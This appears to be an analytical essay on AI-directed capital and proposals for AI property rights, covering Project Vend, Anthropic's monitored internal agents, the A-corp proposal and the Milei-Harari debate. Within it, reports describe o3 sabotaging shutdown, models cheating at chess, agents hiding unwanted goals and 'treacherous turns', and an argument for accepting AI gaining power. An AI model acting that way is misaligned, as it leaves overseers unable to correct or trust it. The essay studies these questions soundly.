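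Progress in AI could also stall. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI development continues without interruption. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on sudden jumps in capability, but it assumes that AI systems keep improving until they outcompete people in almost every role. If agents became good dispatchers but remained poor chief executives, competition would continue to reward firms that kept people in charge.

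### Selling shares and dismissing agents

If an agent is disloyal, owners can sell their shares, or the board can dismiss it. Owners also have a clear motive to act. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on identifying AI agents and holding them liable, points out that a human owner will not be naturally inclined to let a company's assets serve an AI system's private goals.

Selling does not help the owner much, because it transfers the title but leaves the agent in place, and the buyer faces the same competition as the seller. Dismissing the agent is more powerful, but its effect depends on who or what takes over. AI still directs the company if the board replaces one AI agent with another, and a board that brings back human managers gives up whatever advantage the agent had.

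That advantage can be expensive to give up. Suppose a pension fund has $100 million and earns 20% a year when an AI agent invests it and 10% when people do. Over ten years, with all returns reinvested, the fund would grow to about $619 million under the agent and $259 million under the people. Trustees who went back to human managers would need to justify forgoing about $360 million of their members' money. They would still have the right to switch, but the lost returns would make it hard to exercise, much as scattered shareholders have long found it impractical to remove human managers.

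Even so, owners who can choose among many agents have more influence than this reply suggests. Agents that pay good dividends and follow instructions would win business from agents that do not. This competition would make agents serve the goals that owners can check, but it would work less well for goals that are hard to measure, such as treating suppliers fairly or keeping the company simple enough for people to understand. Owners might then lose control over much of what the company does to earn their dividends, while still controlling the dividends themselves.

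Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and kept valuable property, but still lost power to entrepreneurs. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* replies that the aristocracy was never a single class with one coherent interest. The commenter also finds a peaceful transfer of power to AI systems much less troubling if those systems deserve a say in the future, as human children do.

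The first part of this reply helps to explain Millidge's example more than it refutes it, because owners with different interests will find it hard to act together, even when doing so would preserve their power. A weakness of the comparison, though, is that the entrepreneurs who displaced the aristocrats could own factories, whereas AI systems cannot currently own anything.

### How quickly AI-directed capital could overtake the rest

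A simple calculation shows how a small share can become a large one. Suppose AI systems direct 1 unit of capital, which grows by 20% a year, and people direct 99 units, which grow by 10% a year. Both reinvest. After t years the amounts are:

AI-directed capital = 1 × 1.2^t

human-directed capital = 99 × 1.1^t

The two are equal when (1.2 / 1.1)^t = 99, which gives:

t = ln 99 / ln(1.2 / 1.1) = 4.595 / 0.087 ≈ 53 years

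If AI-directed capital grows by 50% a year instead, the answer is ln 99 / ln(1.5 / 1.1), or about 15 years.

| Year | Human-directed capital (units) | AI-directed share at 20% growth | AI-directed share at 50% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 257 | 2% | 18% |
| 15 | 414 | 4% | 51% |
| 30 | 1,727 | 12% | 99% |
| 53 | about 15,500 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 80 | about 203,000 | 91% | over 99.9% |

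At 20% growth, the AI-directed share is small enough to overlook for the first few decades. Human-directed capital also never falls, and by year 53 it is about 156 times its starting size. People would have become far richer while their share of economic decisions halved. This pattern matches what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

The calculation holds even if AI systems are no better at investing than people. Capital grows by its rate of return multiplied by the fraction of that return its managers reinvest. If AI systems and people both earned 20%, but AI systems reinvested all of it and people spent half, human-directed capital would grow by 10% a year and the answer would still be 53 years.

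The result depends on the difference in growth lasting. If it disappeared after 20 years, the AI-directed share would stay at about 5%. The calculation also leaves out taxes and withdrawals. A tax that took a quarter of the returns on AI-directed capital alone would cut its growth to 15% a year and delay the crossing point to about year 103, and a tax that took half would prevent the crossing. If owners withdrew and spent one-twelfth of the AI-directed capital at the end of each year, it would grow no faster than the rest.

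Arguments conflict about whether differences in returns would last. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that everyone will have roughly equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return, so the distribution of wealth would stay almost fixed. The LessWrong post *If all invested dollars are managed by agents* also assumes that everyone has the same powerful AI, but describes a scenario that ends with one giant conglomerate. In it, some agents are lucky early on and gain control of markets that are almost impossible to enter, such as advanced chip manufacturing. They keep expanding because an agent that can copy itself never has too much to manage. A few people end up owning most of the shares, though everyone who invested still owns some.

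The post's conclusion depends on an AI-run company being able to grow indefinitely without becoming inefficient, but the post gives no evidence for this. Trammell and Patel expect large investors to keep an advantage through their access to private companies, which is a more ordinary reason for lasting inequality. But that inequality would be among human owners, and the advantage does not by itself favor AI-directed capital over human-directed capital.

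How fast owners delegate capital to AI systems could matter far more than how much better those systems invest. In the calculation above, people never hand any of their 99 units to AI systems. If they instead hand over 5% of the capital they still direct at the end of each year, and the growth rates stay at 20% and 10%, the AI-directed share passes half in the tenth year rather than the fifty-third.

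The meaning of the crossing point depends on who owns the capital. If people own it all, AI systems decide how to use half of it, but people still have a claim to all the profits and a legal right to dismiss those systems. If AI systems own the capital they direct, they own half of all capital, and people have no shares in that half to sell or vote. People could get some of it back only through taxes, trade or force. Only the first case is possible under current US law.

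### AI-run shops

The 1% starting share is an assumption, not an estimate. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. Small experiments give a more limited idea of what AI agents can manage.

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let a version of Anthropic's AI model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claudius chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over the company's messaging system. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and secretly posed as the wholesalers. Claudius's instructions described it as the owner of the vending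 machine, although it legally owned nothing.

The shop lost money. Claudius did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It sold metal cubes at a loss and offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were almost its only customers. After one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. Anthropic still thought AI middle managers could plausibly arrive before long, because to be worth using they would only need to match human performance at a lower cost in some cases.

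A second phase went better. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models, customer records and better research tools largely eliminated loss-making weeks, and the business expanded to New York and London. Making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped most. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic suspects the shop made money despite Cash.

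The sums were small. In one message, Cash reported revenue of $2,649 so far against a quarterly target of $15,000. Humans also had final approval over spending, because Claudius could research suppliers but could not pay them directly and had to check with a person before buying anything.

The agents were easy to manipulate. During a vote on the new chief executive's name, one employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius then announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to put Cash back in charge. *Wall Street Journal* reporters who later tested the system in their newsroom also found ways to get free goods. In these cases, some of the agent's limited control over the shop passed to people who could persuade it, so an owner can lose power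 without an AI system gaining it.

### AI-led research at Anthropic

Anthropic has published a much larger measure of what AI does inside a company. In September 2026, it announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below it, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.

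None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes full autonomy as an AI system identifying a problem, deciding what work it requires, building and testing a solution, and putting it into use, all without human involvement.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including messages and other documents. Anthropic sorted the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI systems carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

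Anthropic measured its own work and used its own model to rate it. The model could overrate the contribution of other copies of itself, or give AI more credit because agents leave detailed logs that make their work easier to trace. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its employees, so outsiders may eventually be able to check the ratings.

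Even if accurate, the 26% figure is a share of research work, not of compute or money. A human could choose a project, approve its budget and decide how many chips it gets, and Claude could still "lead" the work by carrying it out. Those earlier choices matter more for economic power. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months shows how quickly a company can delegate when it has reason to, but not that Anthropic's managers have lost the ability to redirect the work.

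Supervision on this scale already depends heavily on other software. According to Raj, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions Anthropic analysed. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. About 50 of those reach a human, though staff also supervise agents during their ordinary work.

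Human attention has nevertheless become scarce. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Claude was producing so much code that human review had become the bottleneck in Anthropic's software development. Anthropic could hire more reviewers or slow the agents down, but letting AI systems do more of the reviewing would be faster and probably cheaper.

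## The view that AI systems should be able to hold property

If AI systems are going to direct compute and money, the law could let them own some of it. At present an AI system is itself property, and whatever it earns belongs to the company behind it. Supporters of property rights for AI argue that people would be safer, and eventually richer, if capable AI agents could own things, make binding contracts and lose their property when they broke the law.

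Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, have developed the idea furthest, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. The paper concerns AI systems that can do most human work, plan over long periods and have goals at least slightly different from the ones people want them to have. Here, a system has a goal if it keeps acting to bring about some result and changes its methods when something gets in the way, whether or not it feels anything.

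### Contract, property and the right to sue

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and bring basic tort claims, all of which companies already have. A hospital might promise an AI system a year of compute in exchange for a new cancer treatment, and either side could go to court if the other did not deliver. Today the system could not enforce such a deal. It would also need the right to hold property, because it gains little from the contract if its developer can take the compute away the next day. Tort claims would let it seek compensation for wrongs such as fraud or damage to property. Without them, anyone could get a better bargain from the system by threatening it. Salib and Goldstein leave out political rights such as the vote, which they think would do little to make people safer.

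Proponents model AI systems' property and contract rights on those of companies rather than humans. Companies have no feelings, and legislators gave them rights because doing so was useful. By the same reasoning, a court would not need to decide whether an AI system is conscious before enforcing its contracts. *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) also cites nation-states as a precedent.

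Another approach would protect AI systems because they may be able to suffer, for example by giving them a right not to be switched off. Salib and Goldstein think this would do little for human safety. People could not credibly promise to honour such a right as AI systems became more capable, and the right would help one side only at the other's expense, whereas trade benefits both. They add that people who care mainly about AI suffering should support the package too, because it avoids unresolved questions about consciousness and lets an AI system use money and enforceable contracts to pursue whatever turns out to be good for it.

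In "AI Rights for Human Safety", Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that letting AI systems own property would make humans safer. They reason that an AI system that expects its developer to switch it off or rewrite its goals has little to lose by attacking first. If it could own property and trade, it would have more to gain from lasting peace than from a fight. They support this claim with a game-theoretic model of conflict and trade.

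If AI systems owned property, courts could also punish them. A court cannot fine a system that has no money, and threatening to shut a system down does not deter it if it expects to be shut down anyway. Salib and Goldstein argue that once AI systems had property to lose, the law could forbid them to buy weapons, redesign their own minds or run influence campaigns, and enforce those bans with penalties. This would work only while courts could seize what an AI system owned.

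### The growth argument

The economic case is that AI systems would produce more if they could keep some of what they earned. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short version of a longer academic article, compares an economy of AI workers without rights to historical forced labour and identifies four ways forced labour holds back growth.

- **Effort.** A worker who keeps part of the proceeds has a reason to work well. An AI system with goals of its own could spend its earnings on them, so it would have the same reason.
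- **Innovation.** Workers gain nothing from an invention that their owner will take, and owners may resist inventions that make their workers less valuable. Slaveholders in the American South opposed technologies that would have reduced the demand for human labour.
- **Allocation.** Free workers tend to move to better-paid jobs, which are usually more productive. OpenAI would be unlikely to let its best models work for Anthropic, even if they could achieve more there.
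- **Accountability.** Workers who can own property can make binding promises and pay for the harm they do.

Windfall Trust cites an estimate that the abolition of serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by between 39% and 86% and its total output by nearly 18%. Energy workers in East Germany were less than half as productive as those in West Germany. After the Soviet Union collectivised its farms, the roughly 3% of sown land that remained private produced between 40% and 60% of the country's food.

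Some of these comparisons support the argument better than others. The Russian one is the closest, because it concerns the end of forced labour itself. The German and Soviet ones also reflect central planning, which affected prices, equipment and supplies as well as workers' motives. All of them concern human beings, who get tired and have interests of their own before anyone puts them to work.

The allocation argument does not depend on tiredness, but it is weaker than it first appears. Suppose an AI system can earn $50 an hour answering customers' questions and $500 an hour designing drugs. An owner who knows this will rent it to a drug company and keep the difference. The system ends up in the wrong job only if the owner does not know what the system could do elsewhere, or would lose more by helping a rival than it would earn in rent. With only a few AI developers, the second problem could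 be common.

Giving AI systems property has a price, since people cannot consume what AI systems consume. Windfall Trust's reply is that faster growth eventually makes up for this. In its example, AI systems end up with half of all resources, and people come out ahead once the economy is more than twice as large as it would have been without AI ownership. The time this takes depends on how much faster the economy grows. With growth of 7% a year instead of 5%, the calculation is:

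t = ln 2 / ln(1.07 / 1.05) ≈ 37 years

If people's share of the economy fell to half but growth rose from 5% to 10% a year, they would take about 15 years to catch up with what they would otherwise have had. This assumes that their share stays at half. If growth were 7% and their share shrank by 2% a year (from 50% to 49%, then to 48%), the loss would cancel the gain from faster growth and they would never catch up. Their share could shrink this way if AI systems reinvested more of their income than people did. Windfall Trust would address inequality by taxing large fortunes, whether people or AI systems held them.

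### Why a developer would let an AI system keep its wages

An AI developer can influence what its AI workers want, which no slaveholder could do to the same extent. If a developer can train an AI system to work hard for nothing, it has no reason to build one that works hard for pay. A developer that paid its systems anyway would have higher costs than its rivals.

Windfall Trust suggests that developers could receive a share of what their systems earn. Whether they would accept depends on how much more a system produces when it is paid. Suppose an unpaid system produces $100,000 a year after compute costs, and one that keeps part of its earnings produces $150,000. The developer earns more from the paid system if it receives more than two-thirds of the $150,000. But if training alone could raise the unpaid system's output to $140,000, the developer would need more than 93%, and if training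 could raise it to $150,000, the developer would gain nothing by paying the system.

The growth argument depends on training being imperfect, and *How to Count AIs* gives reasons to expect that it will be. A model's goals come from its training examples and rewards, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the model's stored memory, and these often conflict. Training can also teach the wrong lesson, much as a puppy scolded for urinating in the living room may conclude that the bedroom is allowed. One version of ChatGPT was rewarded for answers that users liked, and it became so agreeable that it encouraged some users in dangerous ideas.

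Training is imperfect, but paying an AI system helps only if the system wants something that money can buy and holds back effort because it is not getting it. A model that flatters users because training rewarded flattery would not necessarily stop if it were paid.

Developers could also watch their systems closely and penalise poor work. Windfall Trust expects this to fail, partly because surveillance and punishment are harder and more expensive with AI systems than with people. The claim about surveillance is doubtful. Anthropic's automated monitor already checks every agent action on its main internal platform, which no employer could do with human staff. It is much harder, though, to tell from those actions whether an agent is doing its best. One of Windfall Trust's other reasons is that it is difficult to collect enough information to assign every system to its best use, and better monitoring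 would not change that.

Competition between copies can also leave AI systems with almost no earnings to keep, even if they have the right to keep them. A developer that can copy a good AI worker for the cost of its compute can keep adding copies until their pay barely covers that cost. To preserve the incentive that comes from keeping earnings, the law would have to limit copying or guarantee AI workers a share of what they produced.

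Developers would probably oppose such rules. Windfall Trust observes that forced labour was often very profitable for the people who controlled it, which gave them the motive and the means to keep it going. By the same reasoning, if AI ownership would be good for the economy but bad for developers, it would have to come from legislation rather than the market.

### Legal integration instead of permanent control

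If training sometimes fails, developers can fall back on AI control, which uses monitoring, restricted access and similar measures to stop AI systems with unwanted goals from doing serious damage. Some supporters of AI ownership doubt that this can work indefinitely. They expect the first capable agents with goals of their own to be too weak to seize power, so developers could still delete or retrain them. An agent that revealed an unwanted goal would therefore probably lose any chance of achieving it. This gives the agent a reason to hide the goal, which in turn gives developers a reason to search harder, and the contest continues as both sides improve.

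Legal integration would give an AI system a lawful way to pursue its goals. Philosophers often use the example of a system that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it cannot own anything, deception may be its best way to get them. If it can earn money, it can buy paperclips openly, and a conviction for theft would interrupt its purchases. Supporters would keep controls in place, extending freedoms gradually and continuing to punish theft and violence. If a system turned out to share its users' goals, it could give them its earnings, so letting it own property would have done little harm.

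An agent that is allowed to own property can still be tempted to cheat, because it can want more than it has. Suppose an agent has $1 million and could double it through a fraud that investigators would detect 30% of the time, in which case it would lose everything. Fraud would leave it with $1.4 million on average, so an agent that cared only about the average would commit it. Now suppose the agent also expects to earn $4 million in the future, which it would also lose if caught. Honesty is then worth $5 million and fraud is worth 70% of $6 million, or $4.2 million, so the same agent would stay honest.

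Owning property best deters an AI agent from crime when the agent has a long and profitable future and courts catch a reasonable share of offenders. It is a weak deterrent if a single crime could make the agent too powerful to punish. Critics also point out that most people obey the law partly because they want to fit in, and AI systems may not share that motive.

Some supporters add a moral argument, which depends on what kind of minds AI systems have. They argue that if an AI system has lasting preferences and can make considered decisions, the fact that it runs on chips is not reason enough alone to deny it the freedom that human children gain when they grow up. They would accept a peaceful decline in humanity's share of wealth and power, but not a violent one. Salib and Goldstein's argument does not require accepting such a decline, so it is easier to accept for people who want humans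 to stay in charge.

### Counting AI systems

All these proposals need a way to identify the owner. A human owner has one body and one lifetime, but an AI system can copy itself, combine with others and disappear within minutes. Salib, Goldstein and the law professor Yonathan Arbel try to solve this problem in *How to Count AIs*.

The paper opens with a fictional case set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a model from another company and works with a group of small, cheap models that examine nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. The records list an AI agent nobody recognises, and the small models no longer exist. It is hard to tell how many AI systems took part, let alone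 which was responsible.

If one of the systems in the story had owned $10,000, a court could have faced any of these problems:

| Difficulty | Question about the $10,000 |
|---|---|
| One agent starts a swarm of copies | Does the original own all of it, or do the copies own it jointly? |
| Models from different companies work together | Do they count as one owner or several? |
| The developer gradually replaces the model, its instructions and its memory | Is the result still the same owner? |
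| The agent exists for only twenty minutes | Who owns the money afterwards? |
| Someone copies the agent together with its memory | Which copy is the owner? |
| Nobody can see the agents' goals directly | How could a court tell whether two agents are really acting as one? |

*How to Count AIs* distinguishes thin identity, which connects an AI system's action to the human behind it, from thick identity, which picks out the AI agent itself. An agent in this second sense is a lasting entity with reasonably consistent goals that can own property and bear the consequences of its actions.

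Thin identity alone would not deter some harms by AI agents. If a supermarket employee attacks a customer, the supermarket may be liable for careless hiring, but the law also punishes the employee, who was best placed to prevent the attack. An AI agent may similarly do something harmful that its user could not reasonably have foreseen or monitored. Making the user pay would compensate the victim but do little to prevent similar harm.

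Thick identity matters because a penalty works only if it reaches the agent whose goals led to the harm. In the paper's example, one identical twin takes the blame for everything the other does. If the guilty twin does not care about her sister, punishing the sister will not deter her. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, one can accept the punishment while the other keeps their money. The law would have to treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

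Experiments hint at how this might work with AI models. In initial tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, OpenAI's older model o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions described the shutdown as affecting "the machine" rather than the model itself. Models that already resisted did so more often when the instructions warned that no other copy existed. *How to Count AIs* infers that some models treat the survival of their copies as partly their own. But the models may have been responding to these small changes in wording rather than to any stable idea of themselves.

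### The A-corp

The proposed solution is the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. Like an ordinary company, it would have legal personality. It exists only as a scholarly proposal and is separate from the AIC, the AI-managed company in Delaware's draft bill.

Control of an A-corp depends on a cryptographic key, a secret code for signing messages with signatures that outsiders can check but not forge. The human owner gives a master key to a managing AI agent. Whoever holds it can spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager can also issue tokens, limited permissions that it can later withdraw.

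In the internet example, the assistant would hold the master key to "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291". It might let one copy inspect network settings but not change them, another research services without buying any, and a third spend up to $100. The other company's model might be allowed only to read the settings and give advice. A bank or supplier would check the token before accepting an instruction, but would not need to know which copy sent it or whether that copy would still exist an hour later.

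The law would treat every action taken with a valid key or token as the company's own. The company could not escape liability by claiming that a subordinate agent had exceeded its authority. After an accident, investigators could trace the token back to the master key, and from there to the company and its human owners.

A public registry would list each A-corp, its owners and the public codes needed to check its signatures. Web browsers already make similar checks billions of times a day to confirm that websites are genuine. The registry could also show what each agent is allowed to do, so a contract that exceeded the agent's limits would fail the check.

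*How to Count AIs* expects that registration would eventually have to be compulsory. Businesses can demand credentials before they sign a contract, but accident victims, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, have no chance to check the registry first. Some agents would also lie about their identity, and some buyers would prefer anonymity or would rather not ask. The paper therefore proposes requiring AI agents to show credentials for economically significant actions, and the businesses that deal with them to check those credentials. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise companies that make decisions through software. These companies often use blockchain technology, which A-corps would not need.

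The A-corp's owners would normally have limited liability. If an A-corp with $50,000 caused $400,000 of damage, the victim could usually recover only the $50,000, unless the owners had ordered the wrongful act, been negligent or left the company with far too little money for its business. *How to Count AIs* defends limited liability partly because it would encourage people to register their agents, but accepts that lawmakers might later make owners pay more. Accident victims have the strongest reason to want that change, since they cannot choose which A-corp harms them.

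An AI system would manage an A-corp, but the company would belong to people, so the AI would not be an owner in the full sense. Salib and Goldstein's package of rights would go further by letting an AI system hold property for itself.

### A warehouse that pays for its own compute

An A-corp shows which human is responsible for an agent's actions. Its designers claim that it would also solve the harder problem of thick identity. They argue that agents need resources, above all compute, and so expect them to guard their company's assets and share control only with agents that have similar goals.

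*How to Count AIs* uses the example of an A-corp that manages a warehouse. The figures here are hypothetical. A human owner puts in $180,000 and gives the master key to an AI agent whose job is to keep the warehouse stocked. Each month, customers pay $120,000. Stock, rent and deliveries cost $90,000 and the agent's compute costs $15,000, which leaves $15,000.

The manager gives one agent a token that lets it read the stock records and a second agent a token that lets it place orders of up to $5,000. Both tokens expire at the end of the month. If the purchasing agent wastes money, the manager does not renew its token.

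A third agent offers to forecast demand. It does this well, but it cares about accurate forecasts, not the business. If it had the master key, it might spend an extra $60,000 a month on compute. The company would lose $45,000 a month and use up its $180,000 in four months. The compute supplier would cut it off, and every agent that depended on the company's compute, including the manager, would stop. A careful manager would keep the key and offer the forecaster a $2,000 budget. The forecaster might accept, even if it had other goals, because it could do very little without a company behind it. This incentive mechanism also gives the manager a reason to obey the law, since damages of $150,000 for an injured worker would wipe out ten months' surplus.

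The second mechanism, selection, takes over when managers misjudge one another. Companies that give their keys to the wrong agents run out of money and close. Over time, the companies that survive are those that, through good judgement or luck, have agents working towards compatible goals. Nobody has to inspect the models or decide how many agents there are. *How to Count AIs* therefore calls A-corps "markets for personal identity".

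Selection favours companies that stay solvent, and a solvent company can still do harm. A well-organised fraud might survive for years if investigators didn't find it. Selection also works only through repeated failures, so it offers little protection against a disaster that could happen only once.

The need for compute constrains an agent only if it cannot get compute elsewhere. An AI model that secretly copied itself to another server would have no company, money or enforceable contracts. *How to Count AIs* compares such a copy to DNA in a test tube. This comparison is fair only if all compute suppliers check the registry and the copy cannot steal compute.

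The manager's interests can also conflict with the owner's. Both mechanisms produce a company that consistently pursues the goals of whoever holds the master key, which may differ from the owner's. In the example, the owner could take the $15,000 surplus as a dividend every month, or wind up the company and keep the remaining money. The manager would then gain nothing for itself from good work. *How to Count AIs* suggests in a footnote that owners of successful A-corps might pay their AI managers a kind of salary, by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals. Salib and Goldstein's safety argument relies on AI systems having something of their own to lose, so it needs some arrangement like this, which an A-corp would provide only if the owner chose to.

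### Treacherous turns, oligarchy and disempowerment

A-corps could also make a dangerous AI system richer. The system might behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave, which researchers call a "treacherous turn". *How to Count AIs* replies that such a system would try to acquire resources anyway. With A-corps, it could do so lawfully and in public view, so a court could confiscate what it acquired, and having a lawful route would reduce what it stood to gain by going rogue. Other A-corps that profited from trade would have a reason to help stop it. The tools that AI managers developed to monitor their subordinates might also help people monitor the managers.

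These replies are more convincing for an AI system that is still weighing its options than for one that has decided to wait. A system that was waiting would pay its taxes, keep its contracts and build up its assets just as a loyal manager would. Its assets would have to be confiscated before it could resist, when it might not have committed any offence that justified confiscation. Other A-corps might not help either, because they could decide that joining a powerful rival was safer than opposing it.

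The remaining objection is that successful A-corps could accumulate so much wealth that AI systems would control a large part of the economy and people would gradually lose their influence. *How to Count AIs* replies that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and use the money to support displaced workers or fund a universal basic income. Such taxes might discourage work less than taxes on people do, because AI systems may have no use for leisure.

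The paper relies on politics to address other kinds of disempowerment. People would keep their votes, and could use them to ban AI systems from critical industries or to allow A-corps to grow only after they had proved trustworthy. They could also require developers to vary how they train their models, so that AI managers did not all have the same goals.

This addresses the complaint about inequality better than the one about lost influence. Voters could keep A-corps in check only while their governments responded to voters. Kulveit and colleagues think a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to do so.

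## The view that AI systems should never be owners

If AI-run companies could become rich enough to weaken the governments that restrain them, the simplest precaution is never to let AI systems own anything. On this view, AI agents may manage money and machines, but people, or companies that people own, must hold the title and answer for the results.

Most Americans seem to agree. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool that humans control. Only 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published the article.

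### The exchange between Milei and Harari

The best-known dispute over AI ownership began on 4 June 2026, when Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, announced a plan in a Financial Times article for "non-human corporations", companies run by AI agents or robots. According to Futurism, the article said that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required", which means such a company could have no human owner.

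Milei and Sturzenegger compared their plan to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, which they credited with introducing limited liability. They argued that AI-run companies need the same legal framework (Buenos Aires Times, *Milei promises tech firms new laws and 'unregulated' AI in Argentina*, 2026). The bill they sent to Congress is more cautious than the article because it requires a human administrator (CNA, *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*). It was still a bill in late September, when experts told the news agency EFE that it could make Argentina a "laboratory of artificial impunity" (carried in ABC Color, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, 2026).

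The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper on 8 June. La Nación published long extracts from his reply in *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026). He accepts that AI-run companies might create enormous wealth, but he calls legal personality a general-purpose key that would also let AI agents into the financial and political systems, with no human answerable for what they did there.

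Milei answered on 18 June in a statement from his office, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026). He argued that legal personality brings AI agents under the law, because a court can hold a company liable, seize its assets or dissolve it.

### Punishing a company that has no human director

Harari's main argument is that an AI chief executive cannot be punished with prison. A human chief executive fears bankruptcy, but she fears ten years in prison more. Harari expects an AI without that fear to do almost anything to avoid bankruptcy, which for an AI-run company amounts to death.

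Milei sees a contradiction here, because if bankruptcy is death for an AI manager, it has more to lose than a human manager and should be more careful to stay within the law.

Each of them could be right about a different kind of company. A profitable company has a future to protect, but a failing one does not. Suppose that a company will certainly close next month unless it commits a fraud that has a 20% chance of saving it. If the fraud fails, a court will dissolve the company. Let V be the value its AI manager places on the company's survival:

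value of honesty = 0

value of fraud = 0.2 × V

The manager prefers fraud no matter how large the fine is, because the company has nothing left to pay it with. A human director would also face prison if the fraud failed. If P measures how much she wants to avoid prison, fraud is worth 0.2 × V − 0.8 × P to her, and she stays honest if P is more than a quarter of V.

Harari also cites an experiment by Palisade Research in which AI models played chess against a powerful chess program. According to the translation in Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood*, some models cheated by tampering with the game when they were almost certain to lose. The result fits the example of the failing company, but it is weak evidence about business because the models faced no penalty for cheating.

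Milei points out that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the fraud at the energy company Enron. But American courts punished individuals as well as the company. Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, spent more than a decade in prison. A company without human directors would have no one in his position to imprison.

Milei also replies that riskier companies make legal personality more useful, because victims need assets to claim against, and he would rather have those than "no protection at all". In the United States, though, victims can already sue the person or company behind an agent. Legal personality would help most when nobody can trace an agent to its operator. A column in Daily Maverick makes this case and calls personality "a leash" for agents that courts could not otherwise summon or fine. But an agent trying to avoid the courts would have little reason to register.

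Governments could also give AI agents legal duties without letting them own anything. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* starts from a proposal that developers should build agents to refuse illegal instructions. The law currently imposes duties only on persons, so agents have none of their own. Legislators could create such duties without making agents legal persons. This safeguard would depend on how well developers trained their agents, whereas Harari wants someone who can fear prison.

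### Finance, courts and politics

Harari says a non-human corporation could own assets, hire staff, trade abroad, sue people and donate to political campaigns. But legislators can grant some of these powers and withhold others. Companies, for example, can own property but cannot vote, and the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose do not include political rights.

Property is hard to keep separate from politics, however. A company that cannot donate to a candidate can still hire lobbyists, pay for research, buy a newspaper or go to court. Brakel expects AI systems with free-speech rights to challenge even modest rules, such as a requirement to label AI-generated content, and thinks they might sometimes win.

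Copying AI agents makes limits on political spending harder to enforce. Suppose a country lets each company donate up to $5,000, and an AI agent sets up 1,000 companies that together give $5 million. A billionaire could try the same thing, but investigators who found her behind all 1,000 companies could treat her as one donor. If the companies had no human owners and a different copy of the agent ran each one, investigators would first have to decide whether the copies were one donor or a thousand.

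Milei worries less about companies than about governments. He thinks AI will make it easier to start a business, so firms will become smaller and competition will keep them weak. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to produce larger firms, and five companies already own most of the world's AI compute. Cheap AI agents could help many people open online shops without making data centres cheaper to build.

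Harari and Milei both use the Dutch East India Company as evidence. Harari describes how it captured the port of Jayakarta in 1619, burned it and built Batavia in its place, as the capital of an empire run for its shareholders. He warns that a country that gives AI systems legal personality could become an "AI state" ruled by non-human corporations. Milei replies that the Dutch company could build its empire only because the state had given it military force and the right to govern territory and make treaties.

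Milei is right about the source of the Dutch company's powers, and his bill would give AI-run companies nothing similar. But many of the merchants behind the Dutch company also helped govern the cities whose representatives approved its charter. A wealthy company may not need public powers at the start if it can later persuade a government to grant them.

### Taking legal personality back

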